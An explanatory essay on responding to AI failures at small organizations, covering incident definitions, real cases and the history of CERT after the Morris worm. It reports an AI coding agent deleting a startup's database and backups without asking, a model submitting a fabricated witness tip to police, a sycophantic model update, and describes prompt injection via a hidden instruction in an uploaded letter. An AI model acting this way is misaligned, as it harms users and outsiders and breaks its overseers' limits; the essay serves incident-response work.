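# Incident response for AI failures at small organizations and among users

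## What counts as an AI incident, and who is involved in one?

Incident response is the organized work of noticing that a technical system has gone wrong, limiting the damage, repairing the system and telling the people who need to know. Computer security has had specialist teams for this since 1988, but the practice is much younger for artificial intelligence. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy democracies, still called "AI incident" an emerging term. In its basic sense, an AI incident is an event in which the use, failure or compromise of an AI system causes harm. Regulators, database maintainers and researchers broadly agree on this but disagree about borderline cases, and where they draw the line determines which events anyone records, investigates or repairs.

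### The parties to a failure

In a hypothetical case, a clinic with two doctors and an office manager rents a booking assistant for its website. A woman uses it to book a stomach examination under sedation for her father and asks whether he may eat beforehand. The assistant answers that a light breakfast is fine, although the correct instruction is to fast. He eats, nobody at the clinic asks whether he has, and under sedation he inhales food and develops pneumonia.

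One company, the model developer, trained the language model that produces the assistant's sentences. Another, the product developer, connected that model to the clinic's calendar, wrote its standing instructions and sells the result to clinics. Both are developers, organizations that build an AI model or system and supply it to others. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or offers it to its own customers. Here the deployer is the clinic, and it is a small deployer because it employs nobody for AI or computer security. The daughter is the user. Her father, who never used the assistant, is an affected outsider, a person or organization harmed by an AI system that it neither runs nor uses.

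Knowledge of the fault and the power to correct it sit in different hands. Under an ordinary contract for such a product the division might look like this:

| Party | What it can notice | Records it holds | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Patterns across many products, if it looks for them | Text that passed through its servers, for as long as it keeps it | The model and its filters |
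| Product developer | Odd answers across all its clinics | Conversations, standing instructions, dates of updates | The instructions, the connected data, the model version |
| Clinic | Patients who arrive wrongly prepared | Appointments and medical records; conversations only if the product displays them | It can switch the assistant off and warn patients |
| Daughter | The answer itself | Perhaps a screenshot | Nothing |
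| Father | The injury | Nothing from the conversation | Nothing |

The father has the clearest evidence of harm but cannot trace it to its source. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem on a larger scale, with signs of an incident spread among cloud providers, downstream developers and the applications that pass on a model's output, so that no single party sees them all. Automated monitoring only partly solves this. The paper cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those services were professionally run, and a clinic with no monitoring presumably depends on its nurses and patients to report nearly every incident.

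Even a person who notices the fault may lack the details needed to repair it. The daughter, for example, knows the address of the clinic's website but may not know which model it uses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers say they need the model, its version, the channel through which the person reached it and the location, because one model appears in many products. Most of the twelve reporting systems it surveyed collect only the model's name or leave the other details to free text.

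### Incident, hazard, near miss, flaw and vulnerability

Longpre and colleagues also collected working definitions of the main terms. The broadest is "flaw", a set of conditions or behaviors that allows a breach of an explicit or implicit policy on safety or security, or some other undesirable effect. A flaw need not involve malice or have hurt anyone yet. The assistant had a flaw from the day it could first give the wrong fasting advice, perhaps weeks before the father's appointment. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations.

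Their list defines hazard and vulnerability identically, as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident, and the only difference is that safety engineers use the first word and security professionals the second. That is accurate about usage but gives little help to somebody filling in a form. It is more useful to keep vulnerability for a flaw that an attacker can exploit. Longpre and colleagues' form does much the same, since it includes a question about whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. The wrong fasting advice is then only a hazard, while a chat window that gives out other patients' appointment times to anyone who phrases the request cleverly is also a vulnerability.

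That list does not include near misses. Perset and Aranda classify them as hazards, their term for events or conditions involving an AI system that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss is thus a hazard that has already occurred as a specific event but did not cause harm.

Their definition of an incident covers four kinds of harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly: injury to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Under the clarifications, harm to health includes psychological harm. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organization's reputation, so a shop that loses money because its chatbot quoted the wrong price has had an AI incident.

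People disagree about whether a near miss should count as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive run by volunteers and researchers, accepts "near harm" events alongside harmful ones. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one where harm has already happened. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to aviation, where international rules require investigation of near misses and forbid investigators to assign blame, and to banking, where supervisors treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. But Sidhu and colleagues note that a wider duty to report burdens both the people who write reports and the authorities who must read them. That objection applies to compulsory reporting and is no reason to turn away a clinic that wants to describe a near miss, provided the record keeps near misses separate from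 harmful events.

### Attacks on AI, harm from AI, and agents beyond their limits

Definitions based on harm don't cover how the harm came about, which responders need to know early. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), presented at a workshop on May 14, 2026, proposes two classes of incident on behalf of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. An *AI cybersecurity incident* is an attack on AI, such as theft of a model or poisoning of its training data. It jeopardizes, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, of other systems that it enables or creates, or of the information stored on them. In an *AI-induced incident*, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm. Examples range from invented facts to flattery that feeds a user's delusions.

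AI-induced incidents can be deliberate or accidental. If a criminal misuses a chatbot to get help with a weapon, the incident is AI-induced because nobody broke the chatbot's security. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) adds that AI can be the target of an incident, a tool for deception (such as writing a better fraudulent email), or a force-multiplier for the attacker or defender. If a thief uses an AI-written email to steal from a clinic that owns no AI, the theft is both an ordinary cybersecurity incident and a misuse of AI.

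Keeping the classes apart is useful because operators have different motives to investigate each. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), security reporting assumes an attacker and a victim, and the victim is the system's operator. AI safety reporting starts from harm to people outside the system. An operator who has lost his own data has a strong motive to find out why, but the father's pneumonia does the clinic little harm until someone connects it with the assistant.

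Attacks also seem to account for a small part of the public record. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports an analysis of 169 incidents from 1988 to 2021, 95% of which involved no attacker. That figure cannot give today's proportion, because the cases predate the spread of general-purpose chatbots. They also came from the news media, and successful attacks may well go unreported. Still, a service that handled only attacks would have missed most of the incidents the press reported in those years.

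NIST's plans may leave the clinic out for another reason. Raunak and Cihon propose guidance on misuse and malfunction that concentrates on harm to national security and public safety, and one man's pneumonia fits their definition more easily than that scope. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of November 2 on the workshop's findings, lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. (US agencies now write "SI", for super intelligence, where the May slides had "AI".)

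In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency defined a further category, the control incident, in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It involves agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools. A control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it.

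*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) follows US law in defining a cybersecurity incident as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardizes information or an information system without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. The system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An agent breaking into another company's computers unprompted is both, but an agent making an unauthorized payment or moving a machine it should have left alone is only a control incident.

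A control incident does not have to cause harm or affect anyone outside. A control near-miss is an occurrence that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The agencies therefore use "near-miss" for events that came close to a loss of control, while the OECD uses it for events that came close to harm. The clinic's assistant stayed within its task when it gave the wrong advice, so its error was not a control incident. The label might have fit if the assistant had canceled other patients' appointments, against its instructions, to make room for the father, although the agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

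### Three hard cases

Suppose the daughter had known better and ignored the advice about breakfast. No harm followed, so the event is a near miss under the OECD's terms and falls outside NIST's AI-induced class. The AI Incident Database could accept it. It might even be an incident under Longpre and colleagues' wording, if the wrong answer broke a policy. Near miss is the most useful label, because the next patient could get the same answer. But only the daughter knows it happened. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries include near-miss surveillance in their fault detection, and nothing comparable is in wide use for AI.

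Suppose that the product developer moves the assistant to a newer model overnight, and in 300 clinics it begins to recommend breakfast. Nobody attacked anything and no clinic changed a setting. Is this one incident or 300? Sidhu and colleagues list the question as open. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database classes similar events involving the same systems as "variants." Perset and Aranda allow for "a series of events" and add that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The simplest solution is to record the flaw once and count each harmful event as a separate incident, since doctors need a list of the affected patients and the product developer needs to know what to fix. Each clinic sees at most a strange complaint or two, while the product developer can see the pattern across clinics. Nelson and colleagues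 note that a service provider may detect attacks early by comparing events across its customers. The product developer can detect a bad update the same way, but only if it collects complaints and somebody reads them together.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. An attacker plants text where a model will read it, and the model treats the text as an instruction. For example, a referral letter uploaded through the booking page might contain a hidden instruction to list tomorrow's patients, and the assistant could comply. Raunak and Cihon put prompt injection among attacks on AI. The leak is also an AI incident under the OECD's definition if it breaches the patients' legal right to privacy. It is not a control incident, because NIST, NSA and CISA treat actions caused by an adversary's injection as instructed.

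All of that assumes somebody has found the hidden line. When the clinic first learns of the leak, an injection, a malfunction and an agent that overstepped its limits can look the same. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) divides the causes of incidents into system factors, contextual factors and the agent's cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. The cognitive errors are the immediate cause, but they arise from the other factors, and tracing them back requires logs. An incident therefore often can't be classified until it has been investigated. A helpline that required callers to classify the incident at the start would turn away those least able to do so.

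### The response cycle

NIST's 2012 guidance described incident response as a cycle of preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review that informed the next round of preparation. A separate team did the work and usually finished within a day or two. Nelson and colleagues dropped this model in 2025 because incidents had become frequent and recovery often took weeks or months. They want responders to share lessons as soon as they have them. The October 2026 practices for AI agents follow five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

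For the clinic, preparing means knowing which assistant it runs, whom to call at the product developer, who may switch the assistant off, and how patients will book in the meantime. Detection begins when a nurse hears about the breakfast or the daughter complains. Someone then has to do triage, which means sorting incoming reports by urgency and by who must act. To respond, the clinic stops the assistant, phones other patients who may have received the same advice, starting with those due in the next day, and has the conversations and version number saved before the product developer changes anything. Besides switching the assistant back on, recovery requires the product developer to correct the instructions or return to the earlier model, and someone to ask the fasting question again in several wordings, because such a system can answer the same question differently each time.

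Reports go to the family, the product developer and, where the law requires it, an authority. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this formal notice to a designated government body from information sharing, a continuing exchange in several directions for learning and prevention.

Nelson and colleagues intend their guidance for most organizations, regardless of size. They say the people involved can include executives, incident handlers, engineers, lawyers, press officers, human resources staff and building security. They add that the handlers may work on contract, or come when needed from a parent organization, a service provider or the police. At the clinic, the office manager fills most of these roles.

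Computer security has arrangements for the parts of this work that one organization cannot do alone. A computer security incident response team (CSIRT) receives reports of incidents and helps to contain and repair them. The first such team took the name CERT, which is now a trademark. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets member organizations in one sector exchange warnings and incident data. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) means telling the supplier about a vulnerability first and the public after a fix or an agreed time. Often a coordinator passes the finder's report to every affected supplier.

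## What goes wrong for small deployers, users and outsiders?

The clinic's patient is hypothetical, but in real failures, too, the person harmed usually knows little about the cause. The five cases below date from 2022 to 2026. The smallest organization among them is a software startup, because AI failures at a two-doctor clinic rarely become public.

### A customer misled by a chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. It answered that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the reduction. He learned that the chatbot had been wrong only when Air Canada turned him down.

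Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and told him the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still refused the refund. Moffatt took his claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small disputes online and does not require a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided on February 14, 2024, the tribunal held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

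The tribunal gave a harmed user an inexpensive way to seek compensation, but the case took fifteen months and depended on a man willing to pursue a few hundred dollars for that long. The order compensated only him and did not require Air Canada to correct the chatbot or look for other travelers who had received the same answer. The case also did not establish what had gone wrong technically, because the airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

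Air Canada is a large company with lawyers, but under the tribunal's reasoning, a small shop that rents a chatbot from a supplier would also be responsible for what the chatbot tells its customers.

### A startup's database deleted

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the company's production database, the live copy its customers relied on, and the backups. Most of what is publicly known comes from the founder, Jer Crane, who published a long account the next day.

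The event involved three suppliers. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Railway hosted the database. According to Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found a mismatch in login credentials, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume without asking anyone.

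The agent's action was only part of the failure. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that PocketOS had not realized the agent could delete live data. Railway's system also wiped the backups once the main database was gone, which Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* says greatly amplified the damage. If PocketOS had stored a recent backup elsewhere, it might have lost only an afternoon.

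Crane also published what he called the agent's written confession, in which it listed the safety rules it said it had broken. If the list is accurate, the event looks like a control incident. The Verge rightly advises caution about details that come from the chatbot, because a model's explanation of its own conduct is also generated text, and an investigator would want to check it against the logs.

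The data loss was obvious to PocketOS, but its customers were in a worse position. These rental firms were affected outsiders, and Crane wrote that some of them could not operate without his software. Their contract was with PocketOS, which itself depended on Railway to recover the data.

Help seems to have come through publicity. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Crane's post drew 4.5 million views and that Railway's chief executive helped to restore data within an hour of joining the public discussion. It gives 30 hours as the time needed to restore the business and estimates that fully reconstructing the data would take weeks. ChatAI is a weak source for the sequence, though The Verge confirms that the company eventually recovered its data. If the sequence is right, the founder got help by writing a gripping post about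 a famous product. A town office that loses its records can't count on getting help that way.

### One supplier, many customers

A real update resembling the hypothetical one that reached 300 clinics overnight, but on a much larger scale, came on April 25, 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, by OpenAI's own account, also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users noticed within days and posted examples on social media, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

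In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that its automated tests and trials with a sample of users had looked good, and that it released the model even though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. Members of the public then noticed and complained about a fault that had passed professional testing. OpenAI could quickly restore the earlier model for everyone, but it could do nothing about advice that people had already followed.

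Customers had to do much more of the work after Drift was compromised in August 2025. Drift was an AI chat agent that companies placed on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and its supplier, Salesloft, connected it to their customer records. Attackers stole the digital keys for those connections and used them between August 8 and at least August 18 to copy data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, a provider of sales databases. Google's threat intelligence team, which investigated the campaign, estimated that more than 700 organizations were potentially affected.

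Salesloft and Salesforce canceled the stolen keys on August 20. At first Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. On August 28 Google's team warned that the compromise was wider and advised every Drift customer to treat all keys stored in or connected to the product as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

Canceling the keys stopped the copying, but each customer still had to find out what the thieves had taken. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned on August 23 that it was affected. Its security staff searched the stolen records, which included the text of customers' support requests, and found 104 of Cloudflare's access tokens. The company replaced them all and then warned its customers. A small deployer would have received the same notices, which changed within eight days, but would have had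 nobody to run the search. The deployer's customers, whose names and messages were in the stolen records, might never have learned of the theft.

### A false tip to the police

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, 2026, a message arrived through the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about old homicides. The writer claimed to remember seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The site automatically marked the message as spam. No investigator received it, and the police did not know it had been sent.

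On October 7 Anthropic told the department that its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had written the message. Officers then searched the site's records and found the message. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), which takes its dates from the police statement, reports that Anthropic had discovered the tip on September 28. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, says Anthropic notified the police on October 8.

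The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though by the dates in their own statement it was closer to three months. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before Anthropic knew about the tip and nine more before it told the police. A rule requiring companies to notify outsiders at once would have saved at most those nine days. Saving any of the other 72 would have required someone at Anthropic to read its test records sooner, or the police to recognize that the message came from software, which nothing in the published text indicated.

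The fault began with how Anthropic set up the exercise. The company had assigned the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected real webpages, and the model then made up a witness. ABC News quotes the company's explanation that its instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

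According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic is changing its training to make such behavior less likely and has notified each government agency involved in this and similar cases. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Cutting off access is easier to rely on than changing the training, because a model without web access cannot submit an online form. Neither measure gives the police a way to detect the next false tip, which might come from another company's model.

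Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact." The police records support that judgment for the Philadelphia tip. Outsiders cannot check it for most of the other cases because Anthropic withheld the names of the organizations, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The police credited their safeguards with limiting the effect, but Landymore reports that they objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as if it came from a person with knowledge of a homicide. A spam filter is also an unreliable safeguard, and officials did not explain why it caught this message. A charity whose volunteers read every message sent to its helpline might have spent hours on a similar one.

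### What the incident counts measure

The Philadelphia tip would not be in any database if Anthropic had not reviewed its records and published what it found. Public counts of AI incidents depend heavily on such disclosures and on press coverage.

The best-known yearly figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, a statistical report. Its 2026 edition gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database, whose editors build most entries from news articles and so can repeat the articles' mistakes. PocketOS is incident 1469 there, with three reports attached. One of them, the Cybersecurity News article, is report number 7311, so the database holds roughly five reports for each incident. That article dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25," although April 25 was a Saturday.

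The OECD's monitor uses software to collect and classify news stories. Its entry on PocketOS, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has a summary marked as AI-generated, an explanation of why the monitor labeled the event as it did, and a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views. Automation lets the monitor cover far more news than volunteers could read, but this entry shows a drawback. It dates from three days after the deletion and records "significant data loss", although the company later restored the data. Since the same event appears in both collections, adding their totals would count it twice.

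Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells products for securing AI agents, so it has a commercial interest in reporting a large number. The cases may still be genuine, and even a few genuine cases would show that an agent can do serious damage without an attacker.

These totals can't be converted into rates, because nobody knows how many AI systems are in use or how many tasks they perform. Incidents could rise from 233 to 362 because AI is used more, without any system having become more dangerous. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that the share of EU firms with at least ten workers that use AI grew from 13.5% in 2024 to 20.0% in 2025. That is an increase of 48%, nearly as large as the rise in incidents. The comparison is crude, because the incident database covers the world and firms that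 already used AI probably used it more.

The count of recorded incidents is also unreliable. Journalists write about famous companies, strange behavior and large losses, and the PocketOS incident had all three. A clinic whose assistant gives bad fasting advice is less likely to be covered, because there is only a sick patient and no obvious link to a computer. Small victims also have reasons to stay quiet, since a shop that reports its chatbot's mistakes advertises them to its customers. Many victims never learn that an AI system was involved. Companies that search their own logs and publish the results also add to their own counts, so a developer with many recorded incidents may simply be more honest than one with few.

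Reporting delays and the way editors group incidents also distort the totals. The Philadelphia tip dates from July but could not have entered any public collection before October. Because of delays like this, a year's count keeps growing after the year ends. Depending on how an editor groups incidents, the Drift compromise could be entered as one incident or as hundreds.

Once an editor has removed duplicates and false reports, the counts still give a minimum number of incidents. The cases behind them show which kinds of failure are possible and how they unfold, which anyone designing a response service needs to know first. But neither the counts nor the cases can establish that one developer's products are safer than another's, or that small deployers suffer more incidents than large ones. A planner also can't use them to estimate how many calls a helpline would receive. That would take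 other evidence, such as a survey that asks a random sample of small organizations what went wrong last year, including organizations that had noticed nothing unusual before the survey.

### How prepared small organizations are

Existing surveys measure exposure and preparation better than they measure harm. In Eurostat's 2025 figures, 17% of small firms (10 to 49 workers) and 55% of large firms used AI. The survey excludes firms with fewer than ten workers, so it would exclude the clinic.

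The UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024* drew on interviews with 2,000 businesses and 1,004 charities, including very small ones, between September 2023 and January 2024. Only 22% of the businesses and 19% of the charities had a formal plan for responding to a cyber incident, compared with 73% of large businesses. The survey is useful because it samples ordinary organizations and the government has no product to sell, but its figures are nearly three years old and concern computer security, where advice and templates have existed for decades. Plans for AI failures are probably rarer still, and a plan written for a break-in may not help when nobody has broken in. The clinic's office manager might follow such a plan by disconnecting a computer and changing the passwords, but this wouldn't stop the assistant from recommending breakfast.

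Surveys of security professionals cannot fill this gap, however large the sample, because they miss small deployers altogether.

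## How did the Morris worm lead to computer emergency response teams?

Until 1988, victims of a computer attack had nobody in particular to call either. That changed because Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science graduate student, released a worm onto the Internet on November 2 of that year. A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without human help, though many people at the time called this one a virus. The Internet then connected about 60,000 computers, mostly for research, and no organization managed it as a whole.

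### The worm and the people who stopped it

The worm exploited a debugging feature in a mail program called sendmail and a programming error in finger, a service that gave out information about a computer's users. It also guessed passwords, and it moved easily between machines that let each other's users in without a password. It destroyed no files. Much of the trouble came from a mistake in the worm's own code. Mark Eichin of MIT, whose analysis appears in the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), found that its check for preventing a second infection of the same machine did not work. Copies piled up and took over the machine's processing time.

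The worm is usually said to have reached 6,000 computers, and Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* still gives that figure as fact more than 25 years later. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, examined where the figure came from in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). It reported that MIT had estimated that the worm reached 10% of MIT's own machines, and that somebody apparently applied that share to the whole Internet, although other sites had different proportions of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate, and estimated the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million. There was no official count, partly because no one was responsible for making one.

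University experts did most of the work of stopping the worm. Programmers at the University of California, Berkeley, had written the version of the UNIX operating system that contained the two flaws. They posted a fix for sendmail on Thursday morning and one for finger late that night. By Friday evening most sites were free of the worm.

### A failure of coordination

During those two days, people who found the worm did not know whom to tell or how, according to a later report by the Defense Communications Agency, which ran the military part of the network. The agency's own monitoring centers did not notice the worm because its traffic looked like routine activity.

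Many sites worked out the same facts separately. At 3:34 on Thursday morning somebody at Harvard posted a warning that named the programs under attack. By the National Computer Security Center's chronology, the warning took 26 hours to reach MIT, whose programmers had by then finished analyzing the worm themselves. The Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory spent about 500 working hours on the incident, although the worm attacked only one or two of its machines. Warnings spread slowly partly because many sites shut off their mail or disconnected from the Internet as a precaution, which also cut them off from repairs.

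The repairs that did arrive conflicted with each other. Staff at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested one by installing it on a single machine and reconnecting that machine, and the worm got back in. Nobody had a way to check who had written a repair or whether it contained malicious code.

The trouble at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, was perhaps the most instructive. Most of the information it received was inaccurate, and some had passed through several people without technical knowledge. The laboratory had no UNIX expert on site, so its staff could not tell which repair to trust, and they did not get a copy of the first repair until Thursday evening. Although few organizations employed more scientists, the lack of a UNIX expert left Los Alamos in much the same position as a small deployer.

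GAO concluded that the Internet lacked a "focal point" for security problems. It also found weaknesses that a central office could not have corrected within days. Many computer managers were researchers who did the job part-time, and some could not recognize that a worm had attacked their machines. A month after the attack, several suppliers had reportedly still not issued fixes, and some sites had not reconnected.

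### From a post-mortem to a telephone line

On November 8 the National Computer Security Center, a branch of the National Security Agency (NSA), brought together more than 75 researchers and administrators to review the incident. They agreed unanimously on eleven recommendations. The first was a coordination center where computer operators could report problems and get solutions at any hour, though staff might answer by pager at night. The group also wanted a team of specialists on call, telephone lines with recorded bulletins in case the network failed, a way to verify the source of a repair, and legal protection for anyone whose well-meant repair did damage. It also urged the government to maintain good relations with the "old boy network" of computer scientists who had responded to the worm, because any new center would need their trust.

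Meanwhile, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency and the Internet's original sponsor, was making its own plan. Two of its researchers, Bill Scherlis and Stephen Squires, had spent 72 hours answering calls and coordinating work at Berkeley and MIT, and neither wanted to do it again. Scherlis wrote a memo to the head of the agency proposing a "National Computer Infection Action Team." Claims Journal reports that on November 14, DARPA's deputy director for research, Craig Fields, ran into Larry Druffel, head of the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They agreed that the institute would start the team.

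That same day, senior defense officials held their own review. The Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) recommended a national center, staffed day and night and jointly directed by the NSA's security center and NIST. It named the Pittsburgh project as the design model. DARPA could move faster because it already sponsored the institute. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), a history that draws on interviews with seventeen early leaders in the field, reports that the center began with only a "handshake agreement."

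DARPA announced the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) on December 6, reasoning that computers and networks had become too varied for any one organization to keep all the necessary expertise in-house (DARPA, 1988). The Pittsburgh office, soon known as CERT/CC for "coordination center," would put experts in touch with affected users and the authorities. DeHart (1989), writing from the institute, described CERT's mission as supplementing the informal groups of experts who already dealt with emergencies.

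The first call came that night from a federal laboratory on the West Coast, which had found an intruder in its computers and wanted to know how he was getting in and why. The case took ten days. Richard Pethia, the manager the institute had put in charge, had hardly any staff at first. By the end of the first week, he had found four colleagues who could help part-time.

Some of the center's staff knew nothing about computer security. Mark Zajicek, who had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering, answered the telephone, wrote down what the caller said and passed it to somebody at the institute with the right technical knowledge. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw this and decided she could do it too, and she later became a leader in helping other teams get started. Slayton and Clarke cite a handbook from the late 1990s that still ranked technical experience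 below the willingness to follow procedures and deal professionally with callers. The arrangement depended on having experts to pass calls to. By June 1989 the center had a core of five people and a list of more than 100 specialists who had agreed to help with problems in their fields.

DARPA paid for CERT, which could recommend a repair but could not order anyone to install it. GAO supported the new team but thought its power to recommend was not enough, and wanted a group of federal agencies to set security policy for the entire Internet.

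### Why one team became many

CERT was meant to serve the Internet's research users, who were its constituency, the term response teams use for the people and networks they serve. Other networks ran different software, and their owners had different rules about secrecy, so DARPA presented CERT as a prototype that other communities could copy.

The Department of Energy began setting up its own team at Livermore in February 1989. The department had over 100,000 computers at more than 70 sites, some of them classified, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). The Defense Communications Agency created another center for users of its military network, who had no central source for software fixes. All these teams offered 24-hour service, but the council noted that none had yet faced an emergency on the scale of the 1988 worm.

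In October 1989 a smaller emergency showed that having several teams could bring back the old problem. A worm called WANK, for "Worms Against Nuclear Killers," spread through computers on DECnet, a different kind of network. Researchers at several sites analyzed it independently and made small errors, so their descriptions did not match and they did not realize they all had the same worm. Responders later said they could have reacted faster if they had had a way to share information among people they trusted.

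In 1990 CERT/CC and ten other teams formed an association to improve cooperation. Nine of the eleven members were US government agencies, and the only foreign one was French. They first called it the "CERT System," which made it sound like part of CERT/CC, and in 1992 they renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). FIRST says in its own history that differences in language, time zone and technical conventions had hampered the early teams. The association gave the teams a way to contact each other and some reason to trust the information they received, while each team remained separate and kept doing its own work.

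FIRST's membership grew from 59 teams in 1996 to 320 in March 2015. SecurityBrief UK's *FIRST marks record growth in global cyber defence* (2026) reports that membership has passed 820 teams in more than 110 countries.

### Trust and money

A team that reports an incident to another may reveal its members' carelessness or a weakness that attackers could use. In the early years, people managed this risk by knowing each other. FIRST's members held small technical meetings closed to the public, usually followed by dinner at a local restaurant. Ken van Wyk, an early CERT/CC employee who organized the first meeting, recalled that trust slowly built up there. Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC vouched for the German research network's team when it wanted to join.

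The Internet grew too large for response teams to rely on knowing each other personally. FIRST required applicants to find a sponsor among its members, describe whom they served and how they protected messages, and win the support of two-thirds of its steering committee. By 1998 they also had to supply an encryption key, so that other teams could write to them privately and verify that messages came from them. This addressed one problem from 1988, when people exchanging fixes by telephone had wondered whether they were really talking to MIT.

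By 1996 companies made up 39% of FIRST's membership, the largest share of any sector. A FIRST task force worried that companies would withhold information because of competition or contracts with paying customers. Slayton and Clarke write that these fears seem to have faded, partly because many early responders moved to private companies and kept their friendships.

European teams wanted more assurance than FIRST's procedure gave them. In 2000 two of their leaders, Don Stikvoort and Klaus-Peter Kossakowski, started the Trusted Introducer, a service that lists teams and, for a fee, checks whether they follow good practice. It had accredited eight teams by the end of 2001 and 48 by 2006. Stikvoort thought accreditation made trust possible but did not create it. For *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Dominioni and Hinkel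 (2025) interviewed and surveyed staff of national teams. They say lack of trust is still "widespread and systemic" and name fear for a team's reputation, competition for funds and close ties to the military among the causes.

Response teams outside the United States constantly struggled for money. When hackers used computers at three Australian universities to attack American and European government sites in 1992, the universities risked losing research funding, because NASA subsidized Australia's connection to the Internet. The universities asked their government to pay for a response team. The government refused, but they started one anyway on a very small budget. The team, AusCERT, opened in March 1993 and later relied on membership fees and some government money.

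EuroCERT, a pilot service for passing incident reports between European countries, closed in 1999 when its two years of funding ran out. It had also struggled because some national teams regarded it as a competitor and they could not agree on what it should do. In 2000, Central and Eastern Europe still had almost no teams, and research networks there were short of funds. European teams found CERT/CC's training materials too expensive to license, so they wrote their own, and the European Commission paid for the courses from 2002 to 2005.

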